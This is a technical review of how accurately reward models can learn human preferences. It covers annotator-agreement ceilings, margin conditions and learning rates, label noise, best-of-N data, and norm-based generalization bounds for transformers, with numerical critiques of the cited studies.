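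Agreement in this study also depended heavily on which summaries the labelers compared. It ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two samples from the same trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient labelers compared a weak summary with a human-written one. Agreement of 65% implies a ceiling of 65% to 77%, and agreement of 85% implies a ceiling of 85% to 92%, so a dataset's ceiling partly reflects how its creators chose the pairs. To choose between reward models, the team kept only validation labels given with high confidence, where they expected 80% agreement with their own judgment. This filter raises the ceiling, so the 72% agreement rate is the wrong comparison for accuracy on the filtered set.

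*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions for the InstructGPT models. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

The team divided its training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time to measure generalization across people. The models predicted the preferences of labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The left-out group is different from the 77.3% group, although the paper calls both "held-out". The 2.8-point drop suggests that a reward model learns some preferences specific to the people who labelled its data. The 72.4% accuracy is almost exactly the agreement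 rate between labelers, but the ceiling on accuracy could be as high as 83.6%.

For the two newer datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter language model and scored them against every annotator's label. The best reached 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2. Two larger published reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better on MultiPref, at 65.1% and 63.8%. All of these models may be near the ceiling, or they may share the same weaknesses. The paper's agreement statistic, a weighted Cohen's κ, corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, so it can't be used in the interval formula.

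A reward model's confidence cannot replace repeated labels for estimating the Bayes accuracy. If its predicted probability p equalled η on every pair, the average of the larger of p and 1 − p would be the Bayes accuracy. But in Zhang and colleagues' study, standard Bradley–Terry models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators diverged as on pairs where they agreed. The researchers also tested whether a small reward difference could identify the pairs where annotators diverged. On a score where 0.5 is chance, the Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49. A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each reward scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and its preference accuracy was almost the same as that of the best Bradley–Terry models.

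Designers judging images disagree even more. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to compare AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Each criterion had 80 prompts with four images each, giving six pairs per prompt. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers drawn from the same panel agree 60% of the time on a 4–1 split and 40% of the time on a 3–2 split, so they agree 57.6% of the time overall. The best preference model trained on this data reached 61.1% accuracy against the panel's majority, which Zhu and colleagues compare with a single-rater ceiling of 74.1%.

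| Data | Annotator agreement | Ceiling for single labels | Reward-model accuracy | Test label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 66.9% | 66.9–79.1% | 66.5% | Single labeler |
| Instructions, Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% | 72.6–83.6% | 72.4% on training labelers, 69.6% on the group left out | Single labeler |
| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | κ = 0.27 | Not computable from κ | 66.4% | Every annotator's label |
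| HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues | κ = 0.39 | Not computable from κ | 68.4% | Every annotator's label |
| Graphic designs, Zhu and colleagues | 57.6%, from the vote counts | 57.6–69.5% | 61.1% | Majority of five |

### Estimating the ceiling from repeated labels

With several labels per pair, a researcher can estimate the ceiling more closely than the agreement rate allows. Simply averaging the majority's share of the labels across pairs gives too high an estimate, because it counts chance agreement as consensus. Three annotators who label by flipping coins always produce a majority of at least two thirds, and their average majority share is 75%, although nobody could predict their labels with more than 50% accuracy. With five such annotators, the average is still 69%.

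The error comes from using the same votes to find the popular response and to check it. Splitting the annotators avoids this. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, does so for emotion labels on texts. Inoshita randomly divides each item's annotators into two groups, builds the ceiling from one group, and scores the classifier on the labels of the other.

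For preference pairs, the method predicts whichever response group A prefers, breaks ties at random, and compares the prediction with a label from group B. Because group A's vote is a predictor, its average accuracy can't exceed Bayes accuracy, and with few annotators it will fall short. The true ceiling therefore lies between the split estimate and the average majority share.

In a rough example from summarization, Stiennon and colleagues compared labelers with researchers on pairs that had enough labels. A single labeler matched the researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If labelers and researchers are draws from one population, the ceiling on these pairs is at least 77% and, by the interval formula, at most 83%. A reward model with 72% accuracy would then be at least 5 points below the ceiling, even though its accuracy equals the agreement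 rate.

Estimates of the lowest possible error are uncertain when labels are scarce, as Inoshita's results show. His main dataset has about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven emotion categories, his estimates ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The estimated share of a classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%, although a share cannot exceed 100%. If a classifier beats its estimated ceiling by more than the confidence interval, he takes this as a warning that the ceiling estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the classifier's accuracy and the ceiling refer to different kinds of test label. Estimation is easier for preference data because each pair has only two options, but most pairs have just one label.

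The 74.1% ceiling for graphic designs suffers from the circularity that splitting is meant to remove. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, divides the votes on the larger side by five, and this counts the designer's own vote. Five designers choosing at random would score 69% on it. (The paper lists 62.5% for random raters, but the vote distribution in its appendix works out to 68.75%.)

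Agreement is much lower when each designer is compared with the majority of the other four. On a 4–1 split, four of the five designers match that majority. On a 3–2 split, a designer on the larger side faces a 2–2 tie and one on the smaller side is outvoted 3 to 1, so the average is 0.3 if ties count as half. Weighting by how often each split occurs gives 0.173 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3, or about 60%.

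Five votes per pair also narrow the interval for Bayes accuracy. Two labels per pair determine only the agreement rate a, and a third adds nothing, because three annotators are unanimous with probability (3a − 1)/2 whatever the distribution of η. From the fourth label on, the votes reveal how much η varies between pairs. For five annotators,

share of unanimous pairs = 1/16 + (5/2)E[d²] + 5E[d⁴].

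The agreement rate of 57.6% gives E[d²] = 0.038. Combining this with the 17.3% of pairs on which annotators were unanimous gives E[d⁴] ≈ 0.003. The distributions of η that fit both values have a Bayes accuracy between about 63% and 69%. The agreement rate alone gives a wider range, 58% to 70%.

Zhu and colleagues tested their model against the majority vote of five designers, so a different accuracy ceiling applies, between about 70% and 81% based on the same distributions. These distributions also imply that a sixth designer would match the majority on 61% to 62% of pairs. The model, at 61.1%, is therefore about as accurate as a sixth designer and at least 9 points below the ceiling. Zhu and colleagues place it 13 points below a single rater because they compare it with designers whose own votes helped decide the majority.

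These estimates assume the designers are independent draws from one population, which may not be true. In each panel, one designer disagreed with the others far more often than the rest did. Zhu and colleagues argue against factions because the panels' majority preferences seldom formed cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But two factions with opposite rankings would produce no cycles either, since the larger faction's order would win every comparison. If the panels do contain such factions, another five designers could have a different majority, and the ceiling for predicting designers in general would be lower than these estimates.

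## When clearer preferences allow faster learning

The distribution of η sets the ceiling on held-out accuracy and also affects how many preference pairs a reward model needs to get close to it. In the worst case, excess ranking error falls in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many pairs. Under margin conditions, which limit how many pairs lie close to an even split, the error can fall in proportion to n^(−1), so halving it takes only twice as many.

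### Two margin conditions

*Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) studies the stricter Massart condition, which requires every pair to satisfy |2η − 1| ≥ h for some fixed h above zero. With h = 0.2, at least 60% of annotators prefer the same response on every pair.

The Tsybakov condition allows near ties but limits how common they are. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, require that

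share of pairs with 0 < |η − ½| ≤ t is at most C·t^q, for every t > 0,

where C and q are constants. Setting q = 0 imposes no restriction. At q = 1, halving the width of a window around one half also halves the limit on the share of pairs inside it. As q grows without limit, the window empties, as it does under the Massart condition.

If η were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 10% of pairs would have η between 0.45 and 0.55, which corresponds to q = 1 and C = 2. Any smooth distribution of η with nonzero density at one half also gives q = 1, so this is a natural default for preference data. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same argument about the gap between the best and second-best action in decision problems with continuous states. In their simulation, the reward lost through wrong choices fell roughly as n^(−0.96), an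 exponent about twice the one earlier theory had predicted.

### Why near ties cost little

Ordering a pair wrongly lowers accuracy by |2η − 1| and happens only when the model's probability p differs from η by at least |η − ½|.

For any threshold t, pairs within t of an even split make up at most C·t^q of the total. Misranking one of them raises the error probability on that pair by at most 2t, so together they add at most 2C·t^(1+q) to the excess ranking error. On every other pair, a mistake requires an estimation error larger than t. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that large errors are exponentially rare, so these pairs contribute little once t is a few times the typical error ε. The excess ranking error is then of order ε^(1+q). If ε shrinks as n^(−1/2), the excess shrinks as n^(−1/2) at q = 0 and as n^(−1) at q = 1.

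Suppose η is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's p is off by 0.05 towards the less popular response on every pair. The model orders 10% of pairs wrongly and loses an average of 5 points of accuracy on those pairs, so it loses only half a point overall. If its errors shrink to 0.025, it orders 5% of pairs wrongly and loses an average of 2.5 points on them, or an eighth of a point overall. If η were just under 0.05 away from one half on every pair, the original error would reverse every pair and lower accuracy by nearly 10 points.

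A different argument covers a model that training selects by counting mistakes on the n pairs. Let V be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the model class, the largest number of pairs for which the class can produce every possible set of labels. Let x be the excess ranking error of some model in the class. Under the Massart condition, each pair on which it departs from the best ordering costs at least h, so these pairs make up at most x/h of the total. The training data can separate the two orderings only through these pairs, which reduces the random fluctuation in the comparison from about √(V/n) to about √(V/n) × √(x/h). Training can prefer the worse model only if the fluctuation is at least x, and solving x ≤ √(Vx/(nh)) gives

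x ≤ V/(nh).

Massart and Nédélec prove this bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, assuming that the class contains the best ordering. They also prove that no learning method can do better than order V/(nh) on every distribution that satisfies the condition.

The fast rate can hold even when annotators often disagree. If they split 75–25 on every pair, two annotators agree only 62.5% of the time, but h is ½ and V/(nh) is just twice its value for noise-free labels. However, the margin condition has no effect until h exceeds √(V/n), which for h = 0.2 takes more than 25 pairs per unit of V. If V is close to the number of parameters, √(V/n) is about 94 for Wang and colleagues' reward models. Since h cannot exceed 1, no margin condition can make the bound informative when √(V/n) is above 1.

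These theorems also assume independent pairs, but many preference datasets reuse responses in several comparisons. *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015) cites a 2008 theorem that gives faster rates for ranking when the pairs come from one pool of n items, and shows that a small fraction of the possible pairs is enough to achieve those rates.

### Exact ties

On a pair with η = ½, either order matches an annotator half the time, so neither is a mistake. Audibert and Tsybakov's condition therefore doesn't count exact ties. The version in *Risk Bounds for Embedded Variable Selection in Classification Trees* (2011) counts them, and the Massart condition doesn't allow any. A dataset of unanimous pairs and exact ties satisfies Audibert and Tsybakov's condition for every q but fails the other two.

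Both answers to an exact tie have the same expected accuracy at test time, but the labels on ties still add noise to training. Suppose that 54% of pairs are coin flips and the rest are unanimous, and that a model class contains two reward models. The models disagree on all the coin-flip pairs and on another 1% of pairs, where the first model is right. In a training set of 1,000 pairs, the first model matches 10 more labels than the second on the unanimous pairs. The difference in the number of labels they match on the 540 coin-flip pairs has a standard deviation of about 23, so training picks the worse model about a third of the time. Without the coin flips, it would always pick the better one. Discarding exact ties before training would therefore help, but a dataset with one label per pair doesn't show which pairs are ties.

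### A fast rate for deep reward models

Luo and colleagues prove a margin result for reward models built from deep networks. They compare the best response to each prompt with any other response, and assume that the share of prompts on which annotators prefer the best one with probability at most ½ + t is no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. The exponent α/(1−α) corresponds to q, so α = ½ is the same as q = 1. Unlike Audibert and Tsybakov, they count exact ties, so the assumption fails for every α if two responses tie for best on even 5% of prompts, although choosing either would be harmless.

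The theorem bounds regret, the average true reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model scores highest instead of the truly best one. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is of order

n^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

Here β measures the smoothness of the true reward function, roughly how many times one can differentiate it before the derivatives become unbounded. When β is larger, the reward for one input is more informative about the rewards for nearby inputs. The letter d now stands for the number of input dimensions that describe a prompt and response.

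Luo and colleagues first prove that the average squared reward error e is of order n^(−β/(d+2β)). They then divide the prompts by the true gap between the best and second-best response. Where the gap is at most t, a wrong choice loses at most t in reward, and the margin assumption limits the share of such prompts. Where the gap exceeds t, a wrong choice requires a total reward error above t, which happens on at most about a fraction e/t² of prompts. Choosing t to balance the two parts gives regret of order e^(1/(3−2α)).

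With β = 2 and d = 10, the first stage gives a rate of n^(−1/7). Without a margin (α = 0), the regret exponent is −1/21, so halving the bound takes 2²¹ (about 2 million) times as many pairs. In the limit α → 1, the exponent is −1/7, and halving the bound takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many. Starting from 800,000 pairs, halving the bound would take 1.7 trillion pairs without a margin and about 100 million in the limit.

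Much of this contrast comes from the proof. On prompts with a clear gap, Luo and colleagues bound the loss from each wrong choice by the largest possible reward. That loss also can't exceed the total reward error on the prompt, and using that error as the bound instead reduces the second part from about e/t² to e/t. Balancing the parts again gives e^(1/(2−α)), and the margin then matters much less.

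| Margin parameter α | Equivalent q | Data needed to halve the bound, Luo and colleagues | Data needed with the tighter charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 0 | 2.1 million times | 16,384 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16,384 times | 1,448 times |
| Limit α → 1 | Infinite | 128 times | 128 times |

The first stage is also loose. For a smooth η, the standard result that Audibert and Tsybakov quote gives a bound of order n^(−β/(2β+d)) on excess ranking error without a margin condition. At β = 2 and d = 10, halving that bound takes 128 times as much data, the same as in Luo and colleagues' best case.

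A bound on regret constrains pairwise accuracy very little. If a reward model scores the best of five responses highest but reverses the order of the other four, its regret is zero, but it orders only 4 of the 10 pairs correctly. Conversely, a model that swaps the top two responses and ranks the rest correctly has 90% accuracy but always chooses the second-best response.

The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of responses, with enough comparisons linking them all, whereas preference datasets usually contain new responses for each prompt. The theorem specifies a network size too, and for 16,384 pairs with β = 2 and d = 10 its formulas give about a million units per layer and 48,384 layers. In their simulations with 16,384 pairs, Luo and colleagues trained networks 3 to 13 layers deep. Regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, and it was close to its minimum over a broad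 range of sizes.

### Do human labels satisfy a margin condition?

Annotator agreement can't answer this, because the two populations with 73% agreement from the previous section have opposite margins. In the first dataset, where every pair splits 84–16, h is 0.68. In the second, which mixes unanimous pairs with coin flips, h is only 0.02 even if the coin flips are really 51–49 splits. The Massart condition starts to help once n exceeds V/h², which takes more than 1,000 times as much data in the second dataset. (The second dataset also has much less at stake on its close pairs, since reversing all of them would cost only about one point of accuracy.)

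Repeated labels on a few hundred pairs would distinguish these two datasets. With five annotators per pair, 40% of pairs in the first dataset would have 4–1 votes, compared with 17% in the second. The graphic-design votes that Zhu and colleagues collected allow a rough check. If every pair had the same split, the observed agreement rate would imply a 69.5–30.5 split, and 38.6% of pairs would have 4–1 votes. The observed share was 36.1%, which suggests a mixture of closer and clearer pairs. The evidence against a uniform split is weak, however, because the difference is small and the same few designers judged all the pairs in a panel.

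Measuring q is harder still, because it depends on the pairs whose preference probabilities are closest to one half. On a nearly tied pair, the share of votes for one response has a standard error of 0.5/√k with k annotators. Telling a 55–45 pair from an exact tie at two standard errors therefore takes about 400 votes, far more than even the summary comparisons with 22 votes per pair provide. Researchers can pool vote counts over many pairs to estimate how many are close, but separating exact ties from 51–49 pairs would need millions of labels. The Tsybakov condition with q = 1 is therefore a plausible assumption for human preferences, but nobody has yet checked it closely.

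### Flipped labels

Flipping a random share ρ of training labels weakens the margin. It changes η to (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), so the distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.3, the margin is 40% of its original size.

Under the Massart condition, flipping labels with probability ρ shrinks h to (1 − 2ρ)h. The bound on excess error against the flipped labels becomes V/(n(1 − 2ρ)h). Excess error against the original labels is 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large, so its bound is V/(n(1 − 2ρ)²h). Training on n pairs with this label noise should therefore be about as good as training on (1 − 2ρ)²n clean ones. The slower √(V/n) bound also changes as if n were multiplied by (1 − 2ρ)².

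| Labels flipped | Signal left | Equivalent share of clean data | Doublings of data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 64% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | 4.6 |

Because accuracy rises slowly with data, this predicts a small loss of accuracy at first and a steep drop as the share of wrong labels nears 50%. Shen and colleagues saw this pattern when they flipped labels, with accuracy holding up until 30–40% of them were wrong. They also varied dataset size, which allows a rough numerical test. On SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7%, depending on the model. Flipping 30% of labels, which is equivalent to losing 2.6 doublings, should then lower accuracy by 6 to 12%. The measured drop was 6 to 15%. The match is imperfect, since the larger models gained least from extra data, yet a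 7-billion-parameter model lost the most accuracy from flipped labels.

The prediction fails on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Between 10% and 25% of the data was enough to reach over 95% of full accuracy, so flipping 30% of the labels should have done little harm, but the models kept only 79% to 93% of their peak accuracy. Even these percentages overstate what the models learned, because random guessing is right 50% of the time. If peak accuracy is 70%, a model that keeps 79% of it is right only 55% of the time. Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as very robust to noise, which holds better for UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena votes, where every model kept at least 92%.

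Flipping labels also made the models look better calibrated. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, expected calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The theory explains this, since noisier labels pull the predicted probabilities towards 50%, which lowers the calibration error of an overconfident model.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on simulated data. They gave between 10% and 80% of the training pairs a new preference probability, drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6, and tested on clean pairs. Regret rose steadily with the share of ambiguous pairs. The new probabilities average one half regardless of the true order, so replacing 80% of the pairs is like flipping 40% of the labels. The 16,384 training pairs are then equivalent to about 650 clean ones.

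Neither experiment tests the fast rate. Random flips raise the constant C in the Tsybakov condition and leave q unchanged, so they should shift the learning curve without changing its exponent. Testing the rate would require comparing learning curves on datasets with different shares of near ties.

### Wider margins from best-of-N data

Developers can also widen margins by choosing which responses to compare. In best-of-N preference data, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and an annotator or another model picks the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either the worst one or one picked at random from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

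The analysis starts with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If F is the share of the language model's responses that are worse than a given response, the reward difference that the data imply between two responses is about (N − 1) × ln(F₁/F₂) when each response is rare. When responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles appear together in a pair, the better one is preferred 60% of the time at N = 2, 77% at N = 4 and 99.8% at N = 16. The margin therefore widens with N even though the annotators are no more certain.

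Increasing N also narrows the range of comparisons. With N = 2, a quarter of the pairs consist of two below-median responses, but with N = 16 almost none do, so the reward model learns little about how to order poor responses. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity called connectivity, which compares how strongly the training pairs and the test pairs reveal differences between reward models. In the simplified case, connectivity can shrink exponentially with N.

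Their main theorem combines the two effects in a lower bound on pairwise accuracy, measured against the true order. Like the Tsybakov argument, it sets aside test pairs with a small gap and bounds the errors on the rest. Wider margins shrink the error term as 1/N², while lower connectivity increases it. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it can guide the choice of N but doesn't give an accuracy figure.

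In simulations, larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%. Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on responses to UltraFeedback prompts, fitting only a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses. Larger N never gave lower accuracy in this experiment.

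Needing fewer labelled pairs saves annotators effort only if they can pick the best of many responses at a glance, which is more realistic for images than for long answers. Pukdee and colleagues say that a knockout tournament finds the best of N responses in about log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. With 16 responses it takes 15, so 2,048 pairs would need about 30,000 human comparisons, against 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset.

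All the labels in this experiment came from an existing reward model that always ranks responses consistently, so η is 0 or 1 on every pair for every N. Human annotators would often confuse the best response with the runner-up, especially at large N, where the top candidates are close in quality. Pairing the winner with the worst response should reduce the resulting label errors, because the runner-up is also better than the worst response, so the label stays correct even if the annotator picks the runner-up as the winner.

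## Bounds from parameter counts and weight norms

Margin conditions speed up learning only once the preference pairs outnumber the VC dimension of the model class, and no preference dataset is that large for a network with billions of weights. A useful bound therefore needs a smaller measure of the class's capacity. Bounds based on the size of the weights instead of their number are even larger for networks as deep as current reward models.

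### Counting the models that training could pick

For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the textbook bound √(p/n) rises from about 94 with 800,000 training pairs to about 265 with 100,000.

The formula comes from the correction that a team with 20 reward models must make before it reports the best one. With N candidate networks, and the n training pairs serving as the test, the margin is √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). If each parameter takes 16 bits, there are 2^(16p) possible networks, so ln N is about 11p and the margin is about 620. For the margin to fit into the 13 points between a reward model with 63% accuracy and a coin toss, ln N must stay below about 3,400, which allows 4,900 bits, or 300 parameters. (Compression bounds exploit this by looking for a short description of the trained network.)

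Counting parameters works better when developers train only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, as Pukdee and colleagues did. With p = 4,096 weights and n = 100,000 preference pairs, √(p/n) is 0.20, so a model with 25% training error would have a test error bound of about 45%, leaving out constants.

Counting bits overstates the richness of a model class, because many different networks give almost the same score as one another to every response. The covering number at scale ε corrects for this by counting the fewest functions needed so that every model in the class is within ε of one of them on all the inputs. A class of models with billions of parameters can have a small covering number if the weights are too small to produce very different scores.

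Rademacher complexity measures the same richness by asking how well the class can fit pure noise. Give each input xᵢ a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is then

Rad(F) = (1/n) × E[ max over f in F of Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, quote the standard result that, for a loss of at most c in size, every model in the class satisfies

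generalization gap ≤ 2 Rad(loss of F) + 4c√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If a network can memorize any labelling of the n pairs, it can make its errors fall exactly on the pairs with a positive sign. Its complexity for the error rate is then ½, and the bound on the gap is at least 1. The remaining term adds 3.7 points at 100,000 pairs and 95% confidence, even for a class with no richness at all.

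Covering numbers can be used to bound Rademacher complexity. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) states the version that transformer bounds use. If the logarithm of the covering number is at most C/ε², the generalization gap is of order √(C/n) times the steepest slope of the loss, up to a logarithmic factor, so C takes the place of the parameter count.

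### From single scores to pairs

These bounds apply to a network that maps one text to one number, but a reward model's loss depends on two scores. If two reward models' scores differ by at most ε on every response in the data, their reward differences r₁ − r₂ differ by at most 2ε. When the annotator chose the first response, the log-loss is ln(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). Its slope with respect to r₁ − r₂ is at most 1 in absolute value, so the two models' log-losses also differ by at most 2ε.

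A cover of the scores on the 2n responses gives a cover of the losses on the n pairs at twice the scale, so the constant C becomes 4C and √(C/n) doubles. The pairs must be drawn independently, but the two responses in a pair can depend on each other.

Bounding the error rate takes another step, because the error on a pair jumps from 0 to 1 when the reward difference changes sign. A wrongly ordered pair has a log-loss of at least ln 2, so the error rate is at most the average log-loss divided by ln 2. This bound can be loose. On pairs that split 70–30, a model that predicts exactly 70% has a log-loss of 0.61, which gives a bound of 88% when the actual error rate is 30%. A better substitute is a ramp loss, which equals 1 when the chosen response scores no higher than the other and falls linearly to 0 as its lead grows to γ. The ramp has slope 1/γ, so the main term of the bound becomes (2/γ)√(C/n).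 Scaling up all the rewards to clear a larger γ does not help, because √C grows in the same proportion.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, prove a bound of this kind for reward models in simulated robot control. Annotators compare two clips of movement, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the summed rewards of each clip. Liu and colleagues trained on only 100 labelled pairs and generated more with a learned simulator. The reward model labelled the new pairs itself, and the method kept those on which an ensemble of three networks was confident and agreed. With probability at least 1 − δ,

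expected log-loss ≤ training loss + ρb + 4 Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

where ρ limits the share of wrong machine-made labels, b is the largest possible loss on a pair, and n counts both kinds of pair. If b is 5 and 10% of the machine-made labels are wrong, ρb is 0.5 nats however many pairs the simulator generates, which is most of the 0.69 that a model scores by always predicting 50%.

The last term is the one for losses between 0 and 1, so for losses up to b it should be b times larger. It also assumes that the generated pairs are independent draws from the same source as the human comparisons, although the simulator produced them and they were selected using the reward model's own confidence. Liu and colleagues give no value for the Rademacher complexity, and counting parameters would not give a useful one. Their networks have layers of 256 units, so the matrix between two such layers alone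 has 65,536 weights. With 100 labelled pairs, √(p/n) is then at least 25.6.

### What the transformer bounds measure

Parameter-counting bounds grow with the number of weights and only logarithmically with their magnitude. Norm-based bounds do the reverse, so they suit networks with far more weights than training pairs.

In a transformer's attention layer, each position in the text receives a weighted average of vectors from all positions, with positive weights that sum to 1. If every vector changes by at most ε, the average also changes by at most ε, whether the text has 100 tokens or 10,000. Edelman and colleagues use this to show that the gap depends on the length of the text only through a logarithm. For a weight matrix of width d, the logarithm of the covering number is of order

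B²Bₓ² ln(dM)/ε²,

where B limits the summed lengths of the matrix's columns, Bₓ limits the length of the input vectors, and M is the number of tokens in the data. With d = 4,096 and 100,000 pairs, increasing the length of responses from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the square root of this expression by less than 5%.

Trauger and Tewari remove the dependence on length altogether. A linear map is determined by its effect on the d coordinate directions, so a cover accurate on those d vectors is accurate on every token. In their version for inputs of limited length, B is the sum of the absolute values of the matrix's entries. Their one-layer bound multiplies B for the attention matrix by norms of the other weight matrices and the scalar head, and it falls as (ln n)/√n.

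For several layers, they adapt Edelman and colleagues' proof. An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and each can magnify it by a factor of up to

s = L_σ B_c B_v (1 + 4B_QK).

Here B_QK is the spectral norm of the matrix that determines the attention weights, B_v and B_c are the spectral norms of the two matrices that transform the vectors, and L_σ is the steepest slope of the activation function. If all four equal 1, then s is 5, and in a 32-layer network the first layer's errors can grow by a factor of 5³¹, or about 5×10²¹.

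The table evaluates the bound in the multi-layer theorem for 100,000 pairs, width 4,096 and spectral norms of 1, leaving out the unspecified constant and the logarithm of n. The sum of a matrix's absolute entries can't be smaller than its spectral norm, so the lowest possible sum here is 1. For an identity matrix, the sum is 4,096.

| Layers | Bound on the log-loss gap, smallest possible entry sums | Bound on the log-loss gap, identity-sized entry sums |
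|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 730 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 21 | 87,000 |
| 8 | 13,000 | 5×10⁷ |
| 32 | 8×10²⁰ | 3×10²⁴ |

The theorem's network keeps rewards between −1 and 1, so its log-loss can't exceed about 2.1. The bound is informative only for networks with one or two layers whose weight matrices each have a single non-zero entry. Spectral norms of 2 would raise s from 5 to 36.

Smaller weights would not solve the problem for real transformers, because their residual connections add each layer's input to its output. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, notes that such a layer can magnify errors by up to 1 plus the original factor. The product over layers then never falls below 1. In this example, the factor per layer is 6.

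Truong sharpens the one-layer bound by using the rank of the matrices as well as their norms, but only sketches the extension to more layers. As the scale ε shrinks, a norm-based cover grows as 1/ε², while a rank-based cover grows only logarithmically. Using the smaller of the two at each scale removes the ln n and leaves a rate of n^(−1/2). The bound has explicit constants. With 100,000 examples, an identity attention matrix of width 4,096 and all other norms equal to 1, it gives a limit of about 1,600 on the Rademacher complexity, which can't exceed 1. Attention heads usually have low rank, so a fairer example is a matrix that keeps 128 of the 4,096 coordinates and sets the rest to zero, which gives a bound of about 126.

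Neither Trauger and Tewari nor Truong computes a bound for a trained language model, so all of these values rest on assumed norms.

### A claimed rate of 1/n

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, claim that excess risk falls as 1/n for networks of any depth. They use a variant of Rademacher complexity that subtracts a penalty for large values, so models far from the best one contribute less. Their general result has the form

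excess risk ≤ (constant/n) × (1 + ln N(ε)) + 8κε + approximation error,

where N(ε) is the covering number, κ limits the slope of the loss, and one may choose any ε.

Li and colleagues appear to make a mistake in the step from this result to their norm-based theorem. In Trauger and Tewari's theorem, the logarithm of the covering number is G/ε², where G contains the product over layers. Li and colleagues insert ln(G/ε²) instead, which takes the logarithm twice. For 32 layers, spectral norms of 1 and 100,000 pairs, their printed formula gives a bound of about 0.02 nats. With G/ε² restored and the best choice of ε, the bound exceeds 10¹⁴ and falls only as n^(−1/3).

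Their rank-based theorem has a similar problem. It uses a covering bound, attributed to Truong, that is proportional to the rank r, but the current version of Truong's bound has r × d in place of r. With that factor, the complexity is roughly the parameter count. Three full-rank matrices in each of 32 layers have 1.6 billion weights in total, so the bound is at least 16,000 for 100,000 pairs.

The proof also assumes that no model beats the best one in the class on any individual input. This holds if some reward model predicts η exactly, but it can fail when preferences contain cycles. The main text reports no experiments that might have exposed these problems.

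### Do the bounds describe scaling?

One defense of such theorems is that they are meant to describe how data requirements grow, not to guarantee how a particular network will perform. Trauger and Tewari give this as a purpose of their work, and Edelman and colleagues present their results as laws of sample complexity, which they test on synthetic tasks. By this standard, a bound of 10²⁰ can still be useful if it changes in the same way as the measured gap.

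The evidence for the prediction about text length is favourable but weak. Trauger and Tewari trained a one-layer transformer on 300 sequences of zeros and ones, each labelled by the majority value at nine fixed positions. They varied the length from 20 to 200 and trained five times at each length. Neither the sum of absolute weights nor the generalization gap showed a trend. However, the logarithmic term in Edelman and colleagues' bound would raise it by only about 9% over this range, and a plot of the worst of five runs can't reveal so small a change. The experiment therefore supports both bounds equally.

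The theorems predict that four times as many pairs will halve the gap. Almost any uniform convergence argument gives this rate, including one that just counts the possible networks with 16-bit weights, so confirming it would not be evidence for norm-based bounds over parameter-counting ones. The prediction also assumes that the norms stay fixed. If the weights of trained networks grow with the dataset, a bound computed from them can rise while the measured error falls, as Valle-Pérez and Louis noted for spectral-norm bounds.

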